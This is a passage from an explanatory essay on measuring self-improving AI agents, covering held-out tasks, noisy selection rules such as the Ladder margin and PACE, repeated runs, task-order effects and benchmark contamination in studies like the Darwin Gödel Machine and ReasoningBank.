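Zhang and colleagues ran a related test, splitting the exercises by programming language. They ran a search using only Polyglot's Python exercises, then tested the resulting agent on the other languages. It did about as well on those languages as the agent from the search on all languages, and far better than the starting agent. This is good evidence against overfitting to Python, although the test is easier than it sounds because exercises repeat across languages.

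Using a different benchmark protects against quirks of an entire collection, such as its format, its grader or its bias toward small repairs. Researchers must first remove any tasks the two benchmarks share, as Wang and colleagues did. A good result on the new benchmark is strong evidence of a general improvement, but a poor one is ambiguous, because the agent may have overfitted or the new tasks may require a skill that the search tasks did not.

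The greatest separation comes from tasks that did not exist during the search, because neither the agent nor the researchers can have adjusted anything to them. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, ran such a test on a script that combined experts' predictions of economic growth in the euro area. The AI agent rewrote this script rather than its own code, but the loop was similar: change the script, score it, and keep the change if the score improves. Three searches tried 661 scripts, scoring them on forecasts for 2000 to 2016. Shin added the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, then scored the winning script from each search on it.

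| | Error in the search years, compared with a simple average | Error in the later years, compared with a simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | 14% lower | 5.5% lower |
| Search 2 | 49% lower | 19% lower |
| Search 3 | 19% lower | 9% higher |

All three winners did worse than their search scores suggested. The third had looked better than the first during the search, but it did worse than simply averaging the experts. The advantage of the strongest method from an earlier study by human economists also shrank, from 8% to 3%, so overfitting is not limited to AI agents. The later period has only 36 quarters, and none of the improvements over the simple average is statistically significant.

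Shin also warns that the language model may have learned about those later years in training. Keeping the data out of the agent's files would not remove that knowledge. For full protection, the tasks must be newer than both the model's training data and the search.

Wang and colleagues tested their agent on SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark with more recent tasks. It solved 27.0% of the Lite version, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader. This shows that the agent is competitive on recent tasks, but measuring how much it improved would require running the starting agent on the same tasks with the same model.

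### Using the held-out tasks once

Tasks hidden from the agent are not held out if their results help decide which version of the agent to keep. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* mentions a system called AIDE² that keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. The results of that evaluation decide which versions are kept, so its tasks are search tasks even if the agent never sees them. A hidden set like this can help in choosing among finalists, as long as another set is kept for the final score.

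The same applies to the researchers' own decisions. If they run five finalists on the held-out tasks and report the best, they are selecting again. They should name one agent in advance, run it and the starting agent on the held-out tasks, and publish the gain on those tasks alongside the gain on the search tasks. If they also compare it with a public agent, they should check whether that agent's developers tuned it on the same benchmark. Aider's developers tested their program against Polyglot for over a year, so Polyglot is not a held-out test for Aider. If researchers go back to improve the search after seeing a disappointing result, they need new tasks for the next final test.

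## Deciding from noisy scores which changes to keep

A search for a better agent involves dozens of decisions about which changes to keep, each based on a noisy score. Noise can cause a bad change to be kept or a good one to be thrown away. Testing the final agent on held-out tasks gives it a fair score but doesn't undo these mistakes.

### Keeping a change if the score rises

The usual rule is to score the modified agent on the search tasks and keep the change if the modified agent solves more of them than the current agent does. Suppose there are 60 search tasks, and a change alters the result on 12 of them. If the change is useless, each of those 12 is as likely to go from failure to success (a win) as from success to failure (a loss). The score rises if at least seven are wins, which happens 39% of the time. If the change is harmful, and each altered result has only a 40% chance of being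 a win, the score still rises 16% of the time.

The search then repeats this decision many times on the same tasks, which statisticians call multiple testing. A researcher who tests 20 useless drugs at the 5% level should expect one of them to appear to work. Simple corrections exist, but they apply only when the list of tests is fixed in advance. The tests in a search are adaptive, because each change builds on the ones already kept and the model that writes it may have been shown the agent's failures on the same tasks.

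*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a set of search questions. The final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions when the search used 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task.

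Small improvements are especially hard to recognise. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) collected 100 written skills, which are instructions added to an agent's prompt, and tried each 8 to 15 times on 11 command-line tasks to estimate which were better. A rule that used only one attempt per task picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Language models that judged the skills were right 45% to 49% of the time. Better skills did exist, since in a separate pool of 100, choosing the best skill for each task raised the success rate about 3 points more than luck would have done with identical skills. But 11 tasks are far too few to detect a difference of that size.

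The DGM avoids part of this problem because a good variant that scores low by chance stays in its archive. Noise still affects which variants it picks as parents and which one the researchers report at the end.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

One way to protect a set of tasks is to limit how much anyone learns from each score. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows why with a table of random numbers and random labels. An imaginary analyst looks for columns that correlate with the labels in both the training data and a separate holdout set, then combines 500 of them into a classifier. Because the analyst used the holdout set to choose the columns, the classifier scores over 63% on it, although no classifier can do better than 50% on new data.

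Thresholdout is a program that lets an analyst check classifiers against a holdout set without direct access to the set. The analyst submits a classifier, and the program compares its training score with its holdout score. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the program returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the scores roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops returning scores. Most checks reveal very little about the holdout set, so the same set can be used for a very large number of them.

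Agent benchmarks are too small for this guarantee. For a search with 80 variants, the paper's theorem requires about 1.3 million held-out tasks to keep every score within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. The theorem's bound is deliberately pessimistic, and the method worked well with looser settings in Dwork and colleagues' own experiment. But their holdout set had 10,000 examples, 20 times the number of tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

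A simpler idea comes from machine-learning competitions, where teams submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose that the leaderboard show a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats that previous best, so the team learns nothing from small random rises.

One version of the margin is s/√n, where n is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task score differences between the two entries. A search can use the same margin to decide which changes to keep. When every task is simply right or wrong, the margin is about √d tasks, where d is the number of tasks whose result changed. If 12 results changed, √12 is about 3.5, so the new agent has to be at least four tasks ahead, which takes at least eight wins out of 12. Requiring this margin, rather than any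 lead, cuts the share of useless changes that get through from 39% to 19%.

Blum and Hardt tested their leaderboard, the Ladder, with an attack. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that happened to score well, and combines them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard, the combined answers scored much better than guessing, though they would do no better than guessing on questions outside the leaderboard's test set. The attack inflated the Ladder's scores only slightly. Blum and Hardt describe the s/√n margin as a heuristic because they don't correct it for repeated use. Its main advantage for a search is that it needs no extra scoring.

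### Scaffolds for competition mathematics

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) shows how noisy scores affect a search for better scaffolds. The scaffolds answered questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, by calling GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, up to ten times per question. A different language model wrote the scaffolds, so this was not self-improvement, but choosing a winner from noisy scores posed the same problem.

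Gideoni and colleagues compared three ways of searching for better scaffolds. ADAS and ShinkaEvolve generate new scaffolds using earlier ones and their scores. Random sampling asks a model for 50 separate scaffolds, with no feedback, and picks the one that scores highest. The researchers selected each method's winner on the 30 questions from 2024, with three evaluations per question, and then tested it on the 2025 questions. For comparison, they also used majority vote, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and gives the most common answer.

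Every searched scaffold scored more than 10 points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, while majority vote dropped only about 5. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would lower all the scores, but the searched scaffolds' 2024 scores were also inflated. The searched scaffolds all did worse than majority vote, which takes a few lines to write, on the 2025 test.

Noise alone could explain the extra loss. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing a score's standard deviation to half a point would take more than 60 evaluations per question. With three evaluations, the standard deviation would therefore be at least 2.2 points. By the formula for the best of many equal variants, the top score among 50 equally good scaffolds would be about 5 points too high.

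When Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times per question, the 2024 scores of all the searched scaffolds fell. Random sampling lost its apparent lead over the other search methods, and a ShinkaEvolve result now had a 49% chance of beating a result from random sampling.

### Scoring the leaders again

Scoring every variant more often would fix this, but it would take a lot of compute. Gideoni and colleagues suggest an evaluation cascade, which takes less. The search scores all variants briefly, then rescores only the leaders with more repetitions. With 50 scaffolds, scoring each one three times per question and the top ten another ten times takes 250 passes through the questions, compared with 500 for scoring all 50 ten times. A good scaffold can still miss the top ten through bad luck, so the first round shouldn't be too brief.

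The final choice should depend only on the new scores, since the old ones carry selection bias. If possible, the new scores should come from new tasks.

In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), an evolutionary search combined small code-writing models into pipelines and scored each pipeline once, on 25 problems per generation. When the researchers averaged five runs of the main configurations, scores fell by 5% to 7%. The best pipeline after rescoring did not come from the search with the highest original score.

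Gideoni and colleagues also propose comparing the leading scaffolds by their probability of dominance. They draw one score at random from each scaffold's repeated scores and calculate how often a given scaffold has the highest, with ties shared. In their example, one scaffold always scores 20%, and another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The erratic scaffold has the higher average, 20.8%, but the steady one wins 90% of the comparisons.

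The better measure depends on what the user wants. Someone who will run the agent on thousands of tasks and count the successes should still choose the agent with the higher average, but someone who gets only one attempt at a whole set of tasks may prefer the steady agent.

When Gideoni and colleagues used both the cascade and the probability of dominance, random sampling found a scaffold that beat all those chosen without them and did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. They made both changes at once, so this result doesn't show how much each one helped. The cascade probably matters more, because it adds new information about the leading scaffolds, while the probability of dominance only summarises the scores differently.

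### How PACE decides

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces the usual rule with a statistical test for each proposed change. The current and modified agents attempt the same tasks, one after another. PACE ignores tasks that both agents solve or both fail, since these tasks give no reason to prefer either agent. Each remaining task counts as a win or a loss for the modified agent.

PACE treats these results as a series of bets. It starts with E = 1 and, after each win or loss, updates

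E = E(1 + λ(2w − 1)),

where w is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and λ is the share of the current stake that it bets. It adopts the change as soon as E ≥ 1/α. If the tasks run out first, it rejects the change. ZayxShawn uses λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, so a win multiplies E by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the change needs to reach 20.

| Results so far | E | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 7 wins, no losses | 17.1 | Continue |
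| 8 wins, no losses | 25.6 | Adopt |
| 10 wins, 2 losses | 14.4 | Continue |
| 11 wins, 2 losses | 21.6 | Adopt |

If the change is no better than the current agent, each bet is fair at best, so a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching the threshold of 20. This holds however often the gambler checks the total and whenever the game stops. Statisticians call a test that allows constant checking anytime-valid. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because someone who checks after every task and stops when the result looks good will find "significant" results too often.

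PACE is much stricter than the other rules. The table below gives the chance that each rule adopts a change that alters 12 of 60 results, assuming the altered results are independent of one another.

| Rule | Harmful change (loses 4 points) | Useless change | Good change (gains 10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if the score rises | 16% | 39% | 95% |
| Ladder margin | 6% | 19% | 84% |
| PACE | 0.1% | 0.8% | 21% |

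With so few tasks, PACE rejects about four out of five changes that would have added 10 points. With 240 tasks, 48 of them with altered results, it would adopt such a change about 90% of the time.

Running more tasks doesn't always help PACE detect a real gain. With λ = 0.5, one loss cancels about 1.7 wins, so E tends to shrink unless the change wins at least 63% of the altered results. A change that alters a fifth of all results and wins 60% of those raises the score by 4 points, but PACE would miss it more than half the time, however many tasks it used. Lowering λ lets PACE detect smaller gains but requires more evidence. With λ = 0.2, the break-even point falls to 55%, but PACE needs at least 17 wins, even with no losses, to adopt a change.

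### Tests of PACE

ZayxShawn tested the method on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. These models solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed edits to their prompts. The search reused 40 problems, and ZayxShawn used a separate 120 to measure whether each adopted edit had helped.

In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt so that removing it would bring a large gain in a single edit. Over five runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the usual rule adopted an average of 3.4 edits per run, and 42% of them brought no improvement on the separate problems. PACE adopted only the one useful edit in each run. Accuracy rose by 57 points under both rules. With the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 74 points under PACE and 54 under the usual rule, but the usual rule's results varied so much that the difference could be due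 to chance.

An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did as well as PACE in this experiment, so the benefit seems to have come mostly from requiring good evidence and less from the betting formula. When ZayxShawn made the planted instruction milder, PACE gained 14 points and the usual rule gained 18.

The other experiment had no large improvement to find, and the models answered with some randomness. Over three runs with each model, the usual rule adopted an average of 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of those edits were not improvements. The smallest model ended 4.9 points worse. PACE adopted less than one edit per run, and accuracy stayed within one point of its starting value.

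This is weak evidence for using PACE to improve a coding agent. ZayxShawn is a sole author with no institutional affiliation, and the models are tiny by current standards. The edits also changed only prompts, whereas a change to an agent's code may alter far more results at once.

The guarantee also applies to each change separately, not to the whole run. A search that proposes 80 useless changes could adopt four of them on average and stay within the 5% limit. Dividing the 5% equally among the 80 changes would protect the whole run, but it would raise the threshold from 20 to 1,600, so a change would need 19 straight wins. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a scheme for runs of unknown length that gives each new change a smaller share of a fixed error budget. The scheme's statistical components are established, but there is no proof that they remain safe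 when combined in a system that proposes its own changes.

Hu and Tang also point out that the guarantee assumes one fixed change and fresh tasks, so a search loses it by reusing its tasks or by testing only the best of several candidates. They compared PACE and several other rules with the usual one, and none of the rules they tested over whole runs reliably produced a better final agent. Their early runs showed the damage that ZayxShawn saw when there was nothing to gain, but their larger, preregistered study did not.

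One possible reason is that the usual rule becomes stricter by accident. Once a change has been kept because of a lucky high score, later changes have to beat that score. This keeps out many bad changes, but it could also keep out good ones. Hu and Tang could not establish how often that happens.

### When each rule is worth its cost

A search should compare agents on the same tasks, whatever rule it uses to decide which changes to keep. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) reports that a search could score variants on random subsets of its tasks and still find candidates nearly as good as those found by scoring on the full set. Reliable decisions depended more on shared tasks and comparable scores than on an accurate score for each variant.

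Keeping any change that raises the score is reasonable early in a search that starts from a weak agent, when a single repair can add many points. On one of Hu and Tang's tasks, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites were improvements. An archive also makes mistakes less harmful, because the search can go back to an older agent. Once the obvious repairs are done, the Ladder margin is a better default. It needs no extra testing and considerably reduces the number of useless changes kept, though it also rejects a few good ones.

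It is worth paying to rescore the top variants before choosing the final agent. At the DGM's estimated price of $350 for 60 tasks, running another 60 tasks on each of the top five would cost $1,750, compared with $28,000 for all 80.

PACE makes sense when adopting a bad change is much worse than missing a good one, as with an agent that modifies itself unattended while people depend on it. It needs a few hundred tasks to be useful, and it has to run both the current agent and the modified one on each task, since the current agent may have been chosen partly because its saved results were lucky. If researchers used PACE to search for improvements with only 60 tasks, it would reject most of the real ones.

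## Repeating the whole run

Even with strict rules for keeping changes and a clean final test, researchers still have only one search and one final agent. If they ran the search again with the same code, model and tasks, they would get a different agent and a different score.

Scores vary for three reasons, and measuring each kind of variation requires a different kind of repetition. An agent that attempts the same tasks twice won't solve exactly the same ones both times. A search repeated from the same starting point will end with a different agent. And an agent that learns as it works may do better or worse depending on the order of its tasks.

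### Scoring the same agent again

The largest measurement of the first kind comes from Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three openly available models, each in two scaffolds at two settings, and ran all 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Although none of the agents modified itself, the best and worst of an agent's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from the agent's average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

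With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, two equally good agents that each attempt the tasks once will differ by more than 4.2 points about one time in 20. Three of the four gains reported for Live-SWE-agent over mini-SWE-agent are smaller than that.

The two settings were temperatures, which control how much chance enters a model's choice of words. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely word, but the scores varied about as much at zero as at the usual settings, because tiny rounding differences in the computation can still change the choice when two words are almost equally likely. In one example at temperature zero, a model's two attempts at a Django task began with the same 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then differed slightly in wording. One attempt then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory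 and solved the task.

Most of this variation doesn't show in the total score, because good luck on one task offsets bad luck on another. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports that its agent averaged 17.9% on SWE-bench Lite over six runs, with a standard deviation of only half a point, but solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. Bjarnason and colleagues found the same with one of their agents, which solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and only 15.5% all five times.

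Scores vary more between runs on a small set of tasks because less of the random variation cancels out. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 4.3 points on 60 similar ones. The result on a single task can vary widely. On a 28-point task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, the same agent scored zero in one attempt and completed the first stage in another.

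Scoring an agent again takes much less compute than repeating the search. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs about nine passes through the benchmark for an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 passes, and a 5-point difference takes two. The last figure is too low, because the calculation treats the standard deviation as known, and two passes are too few to estimate it.

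### Why the run is the unit

Evaluating an agent more times gives a better estimate of how good that agent is, but not of what the search would produce if it were run again. Chance affects which parent is selected, what the model writes and which changes are kept, and every later step builds on the result.

Gideoni and colleagues saw this when they repeated a ShinkaEvolve search for a way to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. With a prompt full of expert hints, all three runs matched the best result that ShinkaEvolve's developers had published, but with a minimal prompt only one run in three did. Someone who ran the minimal version once could have concluded either that it works or that it doesn't.

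Three runs of each version are also too few to show whether the hints helped. Four of the six runs succeeded, three with one version and one with the other. If the prompt made no difference, a split this uneven would still occur by chance 40% of the time. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem in their main comparison, so those results have the same weakness.

The arithmetic shows why extra task attempts can't make up for missing runs. Let σ(search) be the standard deviation in true ability among the final agents of repeated searches, and σ(score) the error in scoring each of them. The average over r runs then has a standard error of

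√((σ(search)² + σ(score)²)/r).

Suppose σ(search) is 4 points. With a thousand task attempts at a success rate of about 50%, the scoring error is 1.6 points, so a single run measures the method to within about 4.3 points. Ten thousand attempts on the same final agent cut the scoring error to 0.5, but the total error only falls to 4.0. Averaging two runs, each with a thousand attempts on its own final agent, lowers the total error to 3.0. Similarly, a medical researcher who took one patient's blood pressure a thousand times would still have tested the drug on only one person. Statisticians use the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of counting such repeated measurements as independent tests.

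The mistake undermines any claim that one search method beats another. It also undermines the claim that an agent's self-modifications caused its gain, because testing that means comparing the run with a second search, a control whose improver stays fixed. It doesn't affect a claim about one finished agent, which needs only repeated scoring on held-out tasks.

### Three runs each for agents with a memory

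The most thorough repetition so far concerns a simpler kind of self-improvement. A memory-based agent writes notes after each task, and these become part of its prompt for later tasks, so the scaffold changes while the model stays fixed. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce, 2026) re-evaluated two such methods. Agent Workflow Memory turns successful attempts into short step-by-step procedures. ReasoningBank writes more general lessons from both successes and failures, and looks up the most relevant ones for each new task.

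Both methods were tested on three web-browsing benchmarks: WebArena (812 tasks), VisualWebArena (910 tasks, some of which require understanding images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). The agents ran on GPT-5 mini. Each method went through each benchmark three times, starting with an empty memory each time. The same agent without a memory also went through each benchmark three times. The model that wrote the notes was told whether each attempt had actually succeeded, which gave the methods some help.

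Ye and colleagues divided the benchmarks into 12 groups of tasks, which gives 24 comparisons for the two methods. In 17 of them, the standard deviation across runs was higher with a memory than without, and in 11 of those it rose by more than half. With ReasoningBank, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points on WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks and from 2.8 to 8.3 points on the map tasks.

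One cause was lucky guesses entering the agent's notes. When a map website failed to load its route planner, the agent sometimes estimated the distance from coordinates with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe. Some of these estimates passed, so the agent wrote down the method and used it again. In runs where the agent recorded the method early, it relied on it more often afterwards.

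The 17 out of 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a standard deviation from three runs is very imprecise and both methods share the same three baseline runs. On SCUBA's administrator tasks, those three runs happened to complete the same number of tasks to within one, so the standard deviation rises by more than 400% for both methods, and one unusually steady baseline is counted as two increases.

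Ye and colleagues later added three more runs of ReasoningBank and the agent without a memory on WebArena. The gap between the best and worst runs widened on most groups of tasks, but adding runs can never narrow it. The standard deviation is a better guide because it can also fall. ReasoningBank's standard deviation rose from 1.3 to 2.5 points on the shopping tasks and fell from 3.3 to 2.8 on GitLab. It was still higher than that of the agent without a memory on five of the six groups.

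The average gains were small. Over three runs on WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the score from 54.8% to 56.3%, a gain of 1.5 points with p = 0.23. If the memory made no difference, runs this variable would show a gap at least that large 23% of the time. With six runs, the gain was 1.4 points and p fell to 0.07, so the memory may have a small real benefit that three runs had little chance of detecting. Agent Workflow Memory lowered the WebArena score by 0.7 points.

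Both methods had looked better with older agents. In its developers' tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasoningBank raised the score on 684 WebArena tasks from 46.7% to 53.9%. The newer agent solved 55.3% of 684 tasks without any memory. Most of the earlier gain may therefore disappear when the starting agent is stronger, but this comparison doesn't show that the gain was due to chance, because both the model and the scaffold had changed.

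### Shuffling the tasks

Earlier tests of these methods gave the agent its tasks in the order the benchmark lists them. Ye and colleagues plotted the success rate of the agent without a memory along that order and found that the easy tasks mostly come first. On WebArena, a learning agent therefore starts with tasks that it can usually solve and write sensible notes about, but real users won't send it their easy requests first.

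So they shuffled the tasks in two different ways and ran each method three times in each order. The table gives average scores.

| Benchmark and method | No memory | Listed order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
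| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points higher than the agent with no memory when tasks ran in the listed order, but an average of 4.5 points lower when they were shuffled. But on VisualWebArena, it did slightly better in both shuffled orders than in the listed one, so shuffling does not always hurt the method.

Ye and colleagues blame part of the loss on notes that don't fit the situation. For example, the agent could only use a browser, but it kept advising itself to use programming interfaces. When they gave the note-writing model clearer instructions, the grading criteria and reports of failed clicks, ReasoningBank recovered 2.9 of the 5 points it had lost in the first shuffle. It recovered only 1.1 points in the second, and they could not explain the rest.

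Two other models also ran WebArena with ReasoningBank. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the score was 40.6% without a memory, 40.5% in the listed order and 37.0% in the first shuffle. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three scores were 49.0%, 51.0% and 48.0%. Shuffling lowered both models' scores, but by less than with GPT-5 mini. The rise in variance was less consistent. The memory increased the standard deviation in 7 of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and only 5 of 12 with Gemini, about what chance would produce.

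A third method, which lets the agent reorganise its notes as files, also failed to help on a benchmark of office tasks. It lowered the score from 24.5% to 22.3% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5% to 29.7% with GPT-5.4 mini. The standard deviation rose in 10 of 16 comparisons.

Together, these experiments give good evidence that runs differ a lot and that task order can reverse a result. The evidence that learning itself makes runs more variable is much weaker.

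Three runs in the same shuffled order don't show how much the order affects the result, and a claim about shuffled orders in general rests here on two examples. It is better to draw a new order for every run and use the same set of orders for each method. The spread between runs then includes the effect of order, without requiring more runs. This isn't necessary for the DGM, because it tests each variant on fixed tasks that don't depend on one another.

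### How often the DGM was run

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM three times on Polyglot. The average score was 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which they take as a sign of consistent and reproducible results. They don't list the three scores, but if each run was scored on the 50 search exercises, only 38%, 42% and 42% fit. The 38.0% in their main results would then be the lowest of the three, so they would not have chosen their best run to report.

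Three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely, however. If final scores follow a bell curve, an observed standard deviation of 2.3 points from three runs is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 1.2 to about 14.

Close agreement between runs doesn't rule out selection bias either, because each final score is the highest of many noisy scores. With 80 equally good variants, the highest score varies less than half as much from run to run as a single variant's score, but it is well above their true score every time. In the main results, the best agent's score fell by about 7 points on the full benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues don't report a full-benchmark score for the other two runs. To measure how well the method does on average, they would have to test the final agent from every run on held-out tasks.

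The reported SWE-bench Verified results come from one run of the DGM and one of each control. The Polyglot results also include no repeats of the controls. The fixed-improver control ended at 39.0% on SWE-bench, 11 points below the DGM, and at 28.0% on Polyglot, 10 points below the DGM's main run. These gaps are the main evidence that the agent's own progress as a programmer mattered. The agreement between the two benchmarks adds some support, but with one run on each side of the SWE-bench comparison, there is no way to calculate how large a gap luck could produce.

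### Intervals from three, five or ten runs

Suppose Zhang and colleagues had run both searches three times and found a standard deviation of 2.3 points in each. With r runs per method and a standard deviation of s in both, the 95% interval for the difference between the two averages is the observed difference plus or minus

t × s × √(2/r).

The multiplier t replaces the usual 2 because a few runs give only a rough estimate of s. For three runs per method, t is 2.78, so the interval is 2.78 × 2.3 × √(2/3) ≈ 5.2 points either way. An observed gap of 10 points would mean a true gap of roughly 5 to 15 points, while an observed gap of 4 would be compatible with no difference.

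More runs help because they make the averages steadier and t smaller. The last column shows the effect of runs varying about twice as much.

| Runs per method | t | Interval if s = 2.3 | Interval if s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.30 | ±9.9 points | ±21.5 points |
| 3 | 2.78 | ±5.2 points | ±11.3 points |
| 5 | 2.31 | ±3.4 points | ±7.3 points |
| 10 | 2.10 | ±2.2 points | ±4.7 points |

Going from two runs to three almost halves the interval, the largest reduction per added run in the table. Five runs per method are a reasonable target for a gap of about 10 points, since they would be enough to detect it even if s were 5. For a gap of 3 points, ten runs are enough only if the method's scores vary as little between runs as the DGM's appeared to on Polyglot.

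The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for the real Polyglot data. The three DGM runs averaged 12.7 points more than the single control run. If the control varies as much as the DGM did, the interval is about ±11 points, so the true advantage could be anywhere from 1 to 24 points. That only just favours the DGM, and nobody has tested the assumption about the control. Two more control runs would have made that assumption unnecessary, and on Polyglot they would have cost much less than repeating the SWE-bench search.

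Researchers should fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them, including any that crashed or got stuck. Adding runs until the result looks good, or publishing only the best one, reintroduces selection bias, this time between whole runs. With three runs and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the best run can be expected to score about 2 points above the method's true average.

### When there is money for only one run

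A single run can still support a useful claim about the agent it produced. The DGM's SWE-bench search cost roughly $22,000, so few groups could pay for five runs. A group with one run can write that "one run produced an agent that solves 50% of these tasks" without claiming anything about what the method usually achieves. The number of runs belongs next to the headline score, because readers tend to assume an error bar covers every source of variation. If the error bar reflects only variation across tasks, it should be labeled as describing one agent.

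The remaining money should go first to scoring the starting and final agents several times on the held-out tasks, because this settles whether the agent really improved. Gideoni and colleagues suggest at least 300 question attempts for a final result, counting repeats, and more if the scores are very noisy.

The next best option is to run several cheaper but complete searches, with a smaller model, easier tasks or fewer variants. The spread of their results gives some idea of how much luck affects the method, but it should not be used as the error bar for the expensive run. The DGM's 2.3-point spread comes from short programming exercises solved by o3-mini, and its SWE-bench runs may vary more or less than that. For comparing two methods, five short searches of each are more useful than one long search of each, unless the advantage is supposed to appear only late in the search.

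Publishing the code, the random seeds, the task order and the full record of the search lets other groups add runs. They should repeat the control as well as the main method, because a single control run limits the comparison even if the main method has been run five times.

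## Checking for memorised and leaked answers

Held-out tasks and repeated runs protect a comparison against luck, but not against memorised answers. If the model's training data contained the benchmark's tasks or solutions, a problem called contamination, that data probably included the held-out tasks as well as the search tasks, and repeating the runs will not remove the effect.

Memorised answers can distort a comparison between two agents even when both use the same model. Both agents can draw on what the model remembers, but if one makes more use of it, that agent's score will be inflated by more and the difference between the scores will be wrong.

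### How a better scaffold brings out memorised answers

Suppose the model remembers a four-line fix to a long file. An agent that can only overwrite whole files, like the DGM's starting agent, will often fail to apply the fix correctly. Once the agent has a tool that replaces a single passage, it can insert the remembered fix directly. The new tool is a real improvement, but on this task it only helps the agent apply an answer the model already had.

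In a made-up example, the model has memorised the solutions to 40% of the tasks, and the search gives the agent better tools for carrying them out.

| Tasks | Share of benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 40% | 30% | 90% | 60 |
| Not memorised | 60% | 15% | 20% | 5 |
| All | 100% | 21% | 48% | 27 |

The researchers would report a gain of 27 points, but someone who used the agent on code that the model had never seen would get a gain of about 5. In general, the reported gain exceeds the gain on unmemorised tasks by

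m × (gain on memorised tasks − gain on other tasks),

where m is the share of tasks that the model has memorised. Here that is 0.4 × (60 − 5) = 22 points. Contamination cancels only if the two gains are equal.

Contamination can also make an improvement look smaller. Suppose 40% of the tasks are memorised, and both the starting agent and the final agent solve 90% of those. If the score on the other tasks rises from 15% to 35%, the reported gain is 12 points instead of 20. Contamination is therefore more likely to exaggerate the gain from a weak starting agent, which can't yet use the model's memorised answers, than the gain from a strong one.

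### What models recall from SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and has since stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit behind that decision. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. It had the task's description, tests and reference fix (the change the project's own programmers made), and 15 turns to draw details out of each model. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

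All three models reproduced material from some tasks. Gemini received only a task's identifier and returned details of the bug report and the fix, including the line numbers. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and GPT-5.2 produced an exact fix from a fragment of the description.

OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model recalled. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this for four other models, including GPT-5.1. Human experts revealed each problem description piece by piece and checked whether the model's replies contained details it hadn't yet seen. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes naming the right file or function, which a good programmer might sometimes guess. On more than 18% of the tasks, the models recalled parts of the fix or the tests, which are much harder to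 guess.

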